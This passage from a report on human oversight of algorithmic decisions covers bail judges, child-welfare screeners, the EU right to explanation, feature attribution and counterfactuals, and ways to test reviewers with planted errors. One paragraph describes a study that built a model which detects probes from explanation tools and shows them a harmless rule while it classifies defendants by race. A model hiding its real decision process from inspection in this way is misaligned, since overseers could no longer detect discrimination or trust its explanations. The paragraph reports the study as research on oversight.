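Private information is information the reviewer has and the software lacks. The call workers could draw on the caller's description of what was happening, which was not used to calculate the score, and on the county's records, where the data were still correct. If the fault had turned a family's earlier welfare cases into a zero, the worker could see those cases in the file.

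Experience probably helped too, because the workers had learned to make these decisions before the software existed and knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. An agency that trains new staff with the score from their first day could lose this skill without noticing.

The workers did not need to understand the model to do this. The software showed them a score without reasons. They did not discover that its inputs were wrong, and the fault continued for some time. They formed their own view of each family from better information, and that view sometimes differed from the score.

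Reviewers in other jobs also use information that the algorithm lacks. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a student advising programme at Georgia State University, in which software suggested which students might need help. About two thirds of the advisers' interventions appeared to draw on such information.

### The few bail judges who beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. The data covered an American city from October 2016 to March 2020, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's account, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. For each defendant, the algorithm produced a risk score and recommended whether to release them before trial. The researchers developed a method to deal with the missing outcomes of defendants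 who stayed in jail.

In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

According to NBER, judges saw the score together with reports on the information behind it, such as whether the defendant was on parole, their earlier arrests and convictions, and their age at first arrest, so access to the files can't explain why some judges did better. The difference seems to lie in how they used what they knew. Angelova and colleagues present suggestive evidence that the better judges relied more on relevant private information and overreacted less to striking facts.

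A defence lawyer might mention at the hearing that her client has just moved in with his parents and started a job. This is new information that bears on whether he will come back to court. A shocking detail in the police report may be just as memorable, but the algorithm may already have taken the offence into account. A judge who raises her estimate of the risk because of that detail could be counting the same fact twice.

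The result is a reason not to let every reviewer override freely on the assumption that the corrections will be good. Review can still be useful, since some people can improve on an algorithm that outperforms most of their colleagues. Individual ability at comparing faces also varied more than job titles suggested. A court would have to measure its judges' decisions to find out which judges it could learn from.

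### Scores and recommendations

Reviewers may react differently to a number and to an explicit recommendation. In Kentucky, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, which created a natural experiment. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's prediction stayed the same.

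The judges had therefore not learned anything new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can point to it if that person then commits a crime. If she releases him against a recommendation, she has to defend the decision alone. The Polish job centre staff who avoided correcting profiles faced a similar risk.

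A score without a recommendation had almost no effect in a recent experiment at a selective American university. Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well. The models differed only in the years of past applications used to train them, yet they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions round, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

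When the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is less precise than the size of the experiment suggests, because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants. The margin of error runs from a slight reduction to an increase of about one percentage point, so a higher score could still have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, from roughly 4% to 5%.

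Even so, the officers did not treat the score as final. They also read recommendation letters, which the models did not use, and the university set no cutoff for automatic admission or rejection. The disagreement between the two models had little influence on the result, which matters to people who worry that an arbitrary technical choice could decide their future. The experiment can't show whether the officers made good decisions, because there is no agreed standard for whom a university should admit. It also can't show whether an officer weighed the score carefully or never looked at it.

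The score helped admissions officers decide where to direct their attention, while Kentucky's judges had an official default to follow or reject. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it is consistent with the Dutch authority's warning that reviewers have less room to reach their own conclusions when they are given a finished conclusion than when they are given facts.

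### When accuracy is not the reviewer's only aim

A judge who decides on bail has to weigh the risk of a new offence against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in laboratory experiments that showing people risk scores changed how much weight they gave to risk compared with other considerations, which could undermine a policy's goals even when people's predictions became more accurate. A judge could therefore estimate a defendant's risk better with the software's help and still make a worse decision, because the score led her to give too little weight to the harm of detention.

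Stevenson and Doleac, whose study Lee and colleagues also describe, examined how judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing for serious crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. However, judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the gains in public safety that its designers had expected.

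Youth can make someone both more likely to reoffend and less to blame, and many judges regard it as a reason for mercy. Overriding a high risk score to be lenient towards a 19-year-old looks like a mistake if the aim is to prevent reoffending, and a study that counts only wrong predictions will record it as an error. The caseworker who excused a claimant in hospital for reporting a job late made the same kind of decision.

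Discretion can also help some groups more than others. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Citing an earlier version of this research, De-Arteaga and colleagues report two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants benefited more even where each judge treated everyone alike. Among defendants with low or moderate scores, judges were also more likely to override the tool for Black defendants than for white defendants.

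Allegheny County's call workers had the opposite effect. Cheng and colleagues calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the periods before and after the county introduced the algorithm and found no significant change in racial disparities. Both findings can be true, because the workers may have kept the algorithm from widening an existing gap.

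These results make it hard to say in general whether a human reviewer makes automated decisions fairer. Kentucky's judges and Allegheny's call workers both had real power to depart from the software, but the effects on Black people of how they used it differed greatly between the two places. An individual defendant or parent could not have discovered these effects from their own case.

### How often reviewers override in practice

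Override rates in working systems vary enormously.

| Reviewers | Output they reviewed | How often they departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| EU passenger information units, 2019 | Automated hits on air passengers | About 81% |
| Allegheny call workers, 2016–2017 | "Mandatory" labels | 34% |
| The same workers | "Mandatory" labels caused by the fault | 43% |
| Polish job centre staff | Profiles of unemployed people | Rarely |

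Much of the variation in rejection rates can come from the software rather than the reviewers. In the example of 100,000 benefit claims, 999 of the 1,089 flags were false, so a reviewer who never made a mistake would reject 92% of the flags. If 97% of a system's flags were correct, the same reviewer would reject only 3%. A low rejection rate may mean that staff are approving everything without reading it, or that they have little to correct.

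The rules for overriding also affect how often reviewers reject the software's output, but they aren't the only factor. Both Allegheny County and the Polish job centres made it harder to disagree with the software than to agree, yet Allegheny's call workers rejected a third of the mandatory labels, while the Polish staff rarely corrected a profile. A trainer had warned the Polish staff against corrections, whereas a call worker could give her supervisor a specific reason, such as something a caller had said that morning.

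The EDPS reports that Durham's custody officers frequently followed the HART tool's forecasts, but it gives no override rate. Even an override rate would not show whether the officers were deferring to the forecasts or agreeing with them, unless we also knew what else they had looked at before deciding.

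## What explanations of a model tell the reviewer

Allegheny County's call workers saw a risk score without the reasons for it. A common proposal for improving human review is to show the reviewer why the model produced its output, in the hope that she will notice when the output is wrong. Whether this works depends partly on which of three kinds of explanation she gets.

A bank that refuses an applicant a loan could describe how its system works in general: software scores applicants on income, debts and past payments, and the bank refuses everyone below 600. It could explain the applicant's own score, which was 590, mainly because she had missed two payments. Or it could justify the refusal by arguing that people with two missed payments often default and that lending them more would be irresponsible. A bank whose software deducted points for ethnic origin could describe the system and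 explain the score accurately and still have no justification for the refusal.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency objected that its method was a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that CK already knew enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. Her challenge led to the leading judgment on the subject, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

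CK had learned very little. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score indicating very good credit, which could not be the reason the operator had turned her down.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

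The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this, because she could not be expected to follow them. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that, for profiling like this, it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

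Scholars had argued for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. The Court found the right in Article 15, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. It reasoned that people can't usefully give their view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

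CK may be unable to check an explanation even if she can understand it. With the expert's list she could, with help, have recalculated her score. If the agency instead tells her that she would have passed had she lived longer at her address, she has to trust that this is true. The word "actually" gives her some protection, since the agency would break the law by describing a procedure it had not used. The Court also said that the agency must explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

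The Court held that a company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. An official or a judge can therefore examine the formula, but only after someone like CK has started a dispute.

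### Who can ask for what

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Two other provisions cover some of the remaining cases.

| Provision | Who can ask | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| LED, recital 38 | A person subject to a solely automated police decision, if national law grants the right | The decision reached |
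| AI Act, Article 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

A suspect can't simply rely on CK's case, because the LED's right of access, unlike the GDPR's, does not refer to the logic of automated decisions. If national law doesn't grant him an explanation, he can only argue by analogy with the PNR judgment.

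Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation need only have decided "on the basis of the output". The article therefore helps the people Metikoš was concerned about, whose cases a person decided with crucial help from an algorithm. It covers some systems that police use to assess the risk of reoffending, so it could give a suspect more than the LED does, although EU or national law may make exceptions. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

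The AI Act doesn't define the "clear and meaningful" explanation that Article 86 requires. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision effectively. That interpretation would bring Article 86 close to the Court's reading of the GDPR. A company might prefer to read "role of the AI system" as requiring only one sentence saying that it used a score.

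### Passing on an explanation

All these rights belong to the person affected by the decision, but that person will often ask the reviewer instead. If the reviewer has never had an explanation of the output, her answer depends on the grounds for her own decision.

A benefits caseworker might write to a claimant that software flagged his file, that she then read his bank statements, and that she stopped his benefit because they showed undeclared wages. This explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if she does not know why the software flagged the file. If the flag had been her main reason, she could not explain the decision beyond saying that the software had flagged it.

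An employee of CK's phone operator asked to review the refusal would have faced the same difficulty. If CK had brought payslips showing that she could easily afford €10 a month, the employee could have approved the contract and given a complete reason. But if the employee had upheld the refusal because of the credit assessment, she could only have repeated the assessment as her reason. Without an explanation, a reviewer who has evidence of her own can more easily justify departing from an output than following it.

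The employee could also forward the credit agency's explanation, but she would be vouching for something she could not check. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information CK received did not match the facts. An operator that wants its staff to answer such questions would do better to require the agency, by contract, to explain individual results.

### Dividing a score among the facts

When a model is too complicated to follow, developers often use a separate method to explain its outputs. The most popular is feature attribution, which divides a score among the facts that went into it. One tool for this, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a joint gain among the players of a game. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had downloaded the SHAP package 193 million times by February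 2024.

Suppose a benefits agency's software estimates the probability of fraud from two facts, a large bank deposit (A) and a recent change of address (B). The score is 20% with neither fact, 30% with A alone, 40% with B alone, and 80% with both. For a claimant with both, the method divides the 60-point increase from 20% to 80% between A and B. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase from each fact across those orders.

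| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 (from 20% to 30%) | 50 (from 30% to 80%) |
| B first, then A | 40 (from 40% to 80%) | 20 (from 20% to 40%) |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

The deposit gets 25 points and the change of address 35, which together make up the 60. With n facts, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

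where S runs over every set of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only those facts. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. For a tool with 34 inputs, like Durham's HART, there are about 17 billion sets of facts, so the software normally has to estimate the shares or exploit some shortcut in the model's structure.

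A caseworker could easily misread the result. If she discovers that the claimant never moved, she might subtract 35 from 80 and expect a score of 45%, but the software gives someone with the deposit alone 30%. If the deposit is the mistake, she might expect 55% when the real score is 40%. At an agency that investigates everyone above 50%, this second misreading would leave an honest claimant under suspicion. These errors arise because 30 of the 60 points are added only when the two facts occur together. The method splits those 30 points equally between the facts, so the two shares don't show that the combination had any effect.

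The shares also don't show whether either fact ought to count. If B were the claimant's place of birth instead of a change of address, the same calculation would still give B 35 points. The agency would need other evidence that moving house is related to fraud, and a legal argument that it may count a claimant's birthplace against them.

The explanation in the example also depends on which people the applicant is compared with. Most models can't calculate a score for someone with no address history, so the explanation tool fills the gap with values from those people. Suppose a bank's scorecard awards two points for each year in the current job, and an applicant has been in hers for five years. If the bank compares her with all applicants, who average five years, her job contributes nothing to the difference between her score and theirs. If it compares her with successful applicants, who average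 eight years, her job puts her six points behind. Both statements are correct, but they would give a reviewer very different impressions of her.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the data that would have led to a different output. In the fraud example, with a threshold of 50%, the software would not have flagged the claimant if either the deposit or the change of address had been absent. The Court of Justice thought this kind of explanation might be enough for CK.

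State and colleagues describe two tools that produce such explanations. DiCE searches for several versions of the person's data that are as close as possible to the real data but get the opposite result. LORE produces a pair of rules, one for the actual result and one for the alternative. For the flagged claimant, the rules might be that the software flags people with both a large deposit and a new address, and does not flag people with only one of them.

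A counterfactual has an advantage over an attribution because anyone with access to the system can test it by changing the data and running the model again, even if nobody understands the model. A caseworker who learns that the deposit belongs to another customer with the same name can delete it and see the score fall to 40%, without having to interpret a chart. A counterfactual also shows the claimant which entries to check for mistakes.

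A decision usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the organisation chooses which to show. A bank could tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with €200 more income a month and leave out that she would also have got it with a different postcode. Both would be true, but only the postcode would make her suspect discrimination. Some counterfactuals, such as being ten years older, are no use to the person.

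Explanations also describe how the model behaves, not the facts about the person it assesses. If the software treats a new address as suspicious, a claimant who moved would have avoided the flag by staying where he was, but his honesty would have been the same.

### Models that people can read

An organisation can avoid much of this by choosing a model that people can follow directly, such as a short scorecard. The reviewer can then read the model itself and doesn't need a separate explanation that could misdescribe it.

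The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argued that an explanation of a black box can't be entirely faithful, since one that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. She also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts like those in a criminal record. One of her examples was a set of rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. The rules predicted rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and classed everyone else as unlikely to be rearrested.

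A judge who reads these rules will see that a 19-year-old man gets a worse forecast than a 19-year-old woman with the same record. She can then ask whether counting sex is justified. An opaque score would not have prompted that question, though she can't answer it from the rules alone.

Readable models have limits. A short list of rules cannot recognise a face, and a scorecard with 300 factors would be open to inspection but too long for anyone to take in. State and colleagues point out that even models experts class as interpretable may need an explanation for ordinary users.

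Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of large language models, but it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### When the explanation does not match the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. A reviewer can rarely judge this, because an unfaithful explanation may sound as sensible as a faithful one.

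Explanations of a model's output call for caution because different methods can explain the same output differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on several datasets, including records of American defendants and German borrowers. The methods often differed on which facts mattered most, in what order, and whether a fact had raised or lowered the score. Data scientists who encountered such differences at work tended to resolve them by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they liked best. A caseworker who sees only one method's explanation doesn't know that another might have directed her to a different part of the file.

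Attribution methods can disagree even when none of them is broken, because they can measure slightly different things, as the example of the applicant's job showed. The effect on the reviewer is still similar to that of a broken method, since nobody has told her what her chart measures.

Organisations can also manipulate explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that classified defendants by race alone. Attribution tools feed a model many artificial cases, and this model detected such cases and applied a harmless rule to them. The tools then often attributed its decisions to the harmless factor. A bank would have to act in bad faith to do this, but its interests differ from those of the customers it refuses. An authority that inspects the model itself, as the Court's procedure for trade secrets allows, is more likely to discover the manipulation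 than a reviewer who sees only the explanation.

Plain-language explanations need the same caution. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a method that turns a language model's internal activity into readable text. The method's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with other techniques.

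### What lawyers wanted from an explanation

State and colleagues asked GDPR experts what they could do with explanations of this kind. They trained a model on data about borrowers in southern Germany, on which it was about 81.5% accurate, and used it to refuse credit to imaginary customers. Nine experts filled in a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers interviewed six. Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and explanations of an individual refusal from two of three methods: SHAP, DiCE and LORE.

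The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The chart of the whole model, which did not cover the customer's own case, helped them least. One expert suspected the chart was misleading because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of getting credit.

The experts were more positive about DiCE's counterfactuals. A small majority thought a customer could use them to contest a refusal. But most did not think the counterfactuals would help anyone verify that the decision was lawful and fair, and they were even more negative about the individual SHAP charts. One said a counterfactual would keep a customer happy by telling her how to do better next time, but would not help her assess the risk of discrimination.

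Two of the interviewed experts wanted the bank to add a justification. The tools' explanations covered how the model reached its result, but a lawyer who contests a refusal argues about whether the bank was entitled to refuse. Another expert thought such explanations are not meant to address lawfulness. That expert may be right about the tools, but the bank still owes its customer an answer about whether the decision was lawful, and a person will have to write it.

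Half of the refusals in the study were mistakes, because the customer would have repaid. The experts' comments on the explanations did not differ noticeably between these and the correct refusals. The researchers had not asked them to find the mistakes, so the study does not test whether they could have, and nine people are too few to represent the profession. But several of the experts struggled with the charts, even though they had more legal training than almost any bank employee who would review such a refusal.

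### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Developers rarely test explanation methods on people. State and colleagues cite a survey which found that only about a fifth had been evaluated in user studies. The results of existing experiments are fairly discouraging, with one important exception.

The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and software performed together. That average covers very different tasks and explanations, so some may help while others do harm.

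In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks in which people and software were about equally accurate, so that each had a good chance of correcting the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Seeing the software's answer and its confidence helped them, but adding an explanation didn't help further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the software's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

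Accepting more outputs can do a lot of damage when most of them are wrong. In the earlier benefits office example, the software raised 90 true flags and 999 false ones. If an explanation made caseworkers 5 percentage points more likely to uphold a true flag and 10 points more likely to uphold a false one, they would catch four or five more frauds and send about 100 more honest people for investigation.

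Readable models did not solve the problem either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants. In most of the experiments, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Those who could see a simple calculation were better at predicting what the model would do. But they were no better at following it when that was useful, and they were worse at noticing large mistakes, such as when the model greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from how odd the apartment was.

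These participants were members of the public with little at stake, and estimating apartment prices is very different from investigating fraud. A trained caseworker who uses the same scorecard every day might cope better with the detail. The result still shows that understanding a model and catching its errors are separate abilities, so an organisation can't assume that staff who are trained to understand a model will notice when it is wrong.

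The exception is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which reports five experiments with 731 participants. People had to find the way out of a maze, and software suggested an exit that was sometimes wrong. Some people also saw the software's proposed path, so they could check whether it went through a wall. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, but in hard ones, where finding the route alone took real effort, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the exit.

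Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue from such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. A person can check a proposed path through a maze by following it, but a caseworker who is told that a deposit added 25 points to a fraud score, and believes it, still doesn't know whether the claimant committed fraud.

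However, the explanation may help her know where to look. If it points to the deposit, she can ask the claimant about it without first searching the whole file. This only works if the explanation names the right fact. If the software flagged the claimant mainly because of his postcode but the chart shows the deposit, she will clear up the deposit and never look at the postcode.

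## Testing whether the review works

An organisation that gives its reviewers more time, better training or explanations of the model still has to check whether this helps them catch more errors. It can treat the software and the reviewer as one system and count the wrong decisions that remain after the review. The override rate is a poor substitute for this count, although it is much easier to collect.

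### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 50 are wrong. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 and override 50 of them.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Software errors corrected | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Software errors missed | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 50 | 20 | 90 |

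Reviewers A and B both override 5% of decisions, but A removes more than half of the errors while B nearly doubles them. If the software makes E errors and a reviewer overrides O decisions, C of them correctly, then E + O − 2C decisions are wrong after the review. This is smaller than E only if C is more than half of O, so a review reduces errors only when most of the overrides are correct.

That rule treats all errors as equally bad. If an agency considers wrongly suspending a benefit five times as bad as wrongly paying one, a reviewer who only cancels suspensions does more good than harm when more than one in six of her overrides are right.

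Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing the override rate with the software's measured error rate. This can expose a reviewer who approves everything, provided she has seen enough cases. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who has checked only 20 decisions has a 36% chance of having seen no errors. But the comparison can't distinguish A from B, because both override exactly as often as the software is wrong.

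A high rate of agreement is just as hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

The bail trial in Dane County shows how to separate deference from independent agreement. Ben-Michael and colleagues knew what the risk tool had recommended even when the judge hadn't seen it. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when it was hidden and about 25% when it was shown, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

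*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers who supervised AI coding agents, distinguishes between how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they found and fixed a defect the researchers had planted. Time stamps and override logs record only what reviewers did to check. To measure whether reviewers find and fix errors, an organisation needs cases whose correct answer it already knows.

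### Planting known errors

Seeded errors are wrong outputs that someone mixes in with the real ones. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of seeded errors she catches. The test should also include correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. On such a test, A would catch about 80% of the errors and reject 1% of the correct outputs, while B would catch 10% of the errors and reject 5% of the correct outputs.

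Many airports test their security staff with software that projects stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. The software then tells the screener whether she found or missed the planted item. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these items. If a screener's detection rate is too low, EU rules at many airports require her to retrain and pass a test before she returns to the job.

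The planted items also keep screeners alert, because people miss more threats when threats are very rare. If a benefits agency planted errors in only one week of the year, its reviewers would be more alert that week, and the result would overstate how well they caught errors in the other 51 weeks.

Planted cases have to look real, because a screener who learns to recognise the fakes can improve her score without getting better at finding bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's planted images, and 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. In earlier interviews, screeners had mentioned a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

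A forensic laboratory in Houston, Texas, has disguised its tests more successfully. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff who do no casework prepare blood samples, drugs, bullets and fingerprints for invented people and send them through the police property room in the usual packaging. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 samples, and analysts recognised 51 as tests.

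Announcing a test would be simpler, but *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate accuracy, because analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 American study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones.

Even a well-disguised test covers only the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. A caseworker might catch every planted misplaced comma and still miss the software's mistakes about who lives with whom. To measure this gap, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the software's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of planted errors she misses. If she misses 30% of the software's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the test has made her look much better than she is. To calculate the ratio, someone has to re-examine real cases and find the errors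 she missed.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests to checking a measuring instrument's calibration. An instrument that fails the check cannot be called accurate, but one that passes may still give inaccurate measurements in the field.

### How much a small test can show

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but at the usual 95% confidence level her true catch rate could be roughly 70% to 97%. The test therefore can't show whether she misses 30% of errors, which would be a serious problem for the agency, or only 3%, which would hardly be one. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the range to about 85–93%. An agency could reach 200 by giving ten reviewers 20 planted errors each, but this would measure only the team's catch rate fairly well, and each reviewer's badly.

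The same caution applies when a check finds no errors. Suppose an auditor re-examines 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds none that are wrong. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year could still be making almost 1,000 wrong ones.

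The auditor must also be able to recognise errors. If she notices only 80% of them, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.25%. If only 30 of the 300 cases concern people born abroad, finding no errors among those 30 shows only that the error rate for that group is below about 10%. A sample large enough for the whole population may therefore be far too small to rule out discrimination.

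### Deciding before the output appears, or without it

Cognitive forcing requires reviewers to decide before they see the software's output. If they may then change their answers, it can also be used to measure how the software affects them. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 old cases with known answers, and gets 140 right on her own and 150 after seeing the output. That net gain of 10 may consist of 25 mistakes she corrected and 15 right answers she abandoned. The 15 abandoned answers directly measure how often the software misled her, which cannot be worked out from the final score or the override rate.

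If nobody knows the right answers, comparing a reviewer's decisions before and after she sees the system's output shows only how often she changes her mind. Deciding first may also make her more careful than usual, so the result describes a review in which people always decide first. An organisation that likes the result should make deciding first its normal procedure.

Having the reviewer periodically decide cases without seeing the software's output tests whether she can still do the job herself. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the dilemma that people need expertise to oversee software but may lose it by using the software, through lack of practice and feedback. An annual test on 50 closed cases could show a large decline over several years, but it would show little about whether she uses her skill when she can see the software's answer.

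The organisation can also measure what the software contributes by choosing at random which cases reviewers handle with its output and which without, as the Dane County trial did. Closed cases are safer for this, because it would be hard to defend hiding a warning about a child in danger to see whether a call worker notices the danger herself.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

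The EDPS distinguishes two ways of using a second reviewer. In a sequential review, the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first reviewer's decision. In a parallel review, each reviewer decides without knowing the other's answer. A sequential review may catch mistakes, but only a parallel review provides two independent measurements.

In Houston's firearms section, the second examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In some cases, managers hide these from the second examiner and compare the two results before letting the examiners discuss any difference.

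Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose A finds 30 errors in a batch of decisions and B finds 24, including 18 that A also found. A caught 18 of B's 24, or 75%. If A catches 75% of all errors, her 30 are 75% of a total of 40. Together they found 36, so both missed about four.

This estimate assumes that the errors A overlooks are no harder for B to find than any others. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. He attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes. If the same is true of two caseworkers, more than four errors remain, and close agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right, because they may simply think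 alike.

### Sampling decisions and following up outcomes

Of these tests, only a random sample of finished decisions measures how many of the software's real errors get past the reviewer. The sample has to include accepted outputs as well as rejected ones. An auditor who examined only the overrides would find that 10 of A's 50 and 45 of B's 50 were wrong, but would not see the 10 errors among the 950 outputs that A accepted or the 45 among the 950 that B accepted. A fraud office should also sample claims that the software never flagged, because no reviewer sees those.

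The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software is unsure. This finds more errors, but the auditor has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate. Riz à Porta and colleagues had to make this correction because they deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed.

Sampling comes too late for many of the people affected. The EDPS points out that a decision may cause harm before anyone checks it, and that the check itself does not protect people whose cases are not selected. Those people benefit only if the organisation uses the findings to correct the software or reopen similar cases.

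Finally, an organisation can track what happened to the people whose cases were reviewed. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm, and tracking outcomes comes closest to measuring that. But it is slow, and many outcomes stay unknown because of the reviewers' own decisions. A fraud office could learn some of them by investigating a small random sample of the flags its reviewers dismissed. Some honest people would then be investigated after a reviewer had cleared them, so the office should check existing records first. A court can't run the equivalent test, because it would have to release defendants whom a judge considers dangerous.

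### The EDPS's analysis and checklist

In its September 2025 analysis, the EDPS recommended regular external audits that cover people as well as software, including how far reviewers depend on the software's outputs. It also called for standard ways to measure human oversight, warning that without them oversight could become a formality.

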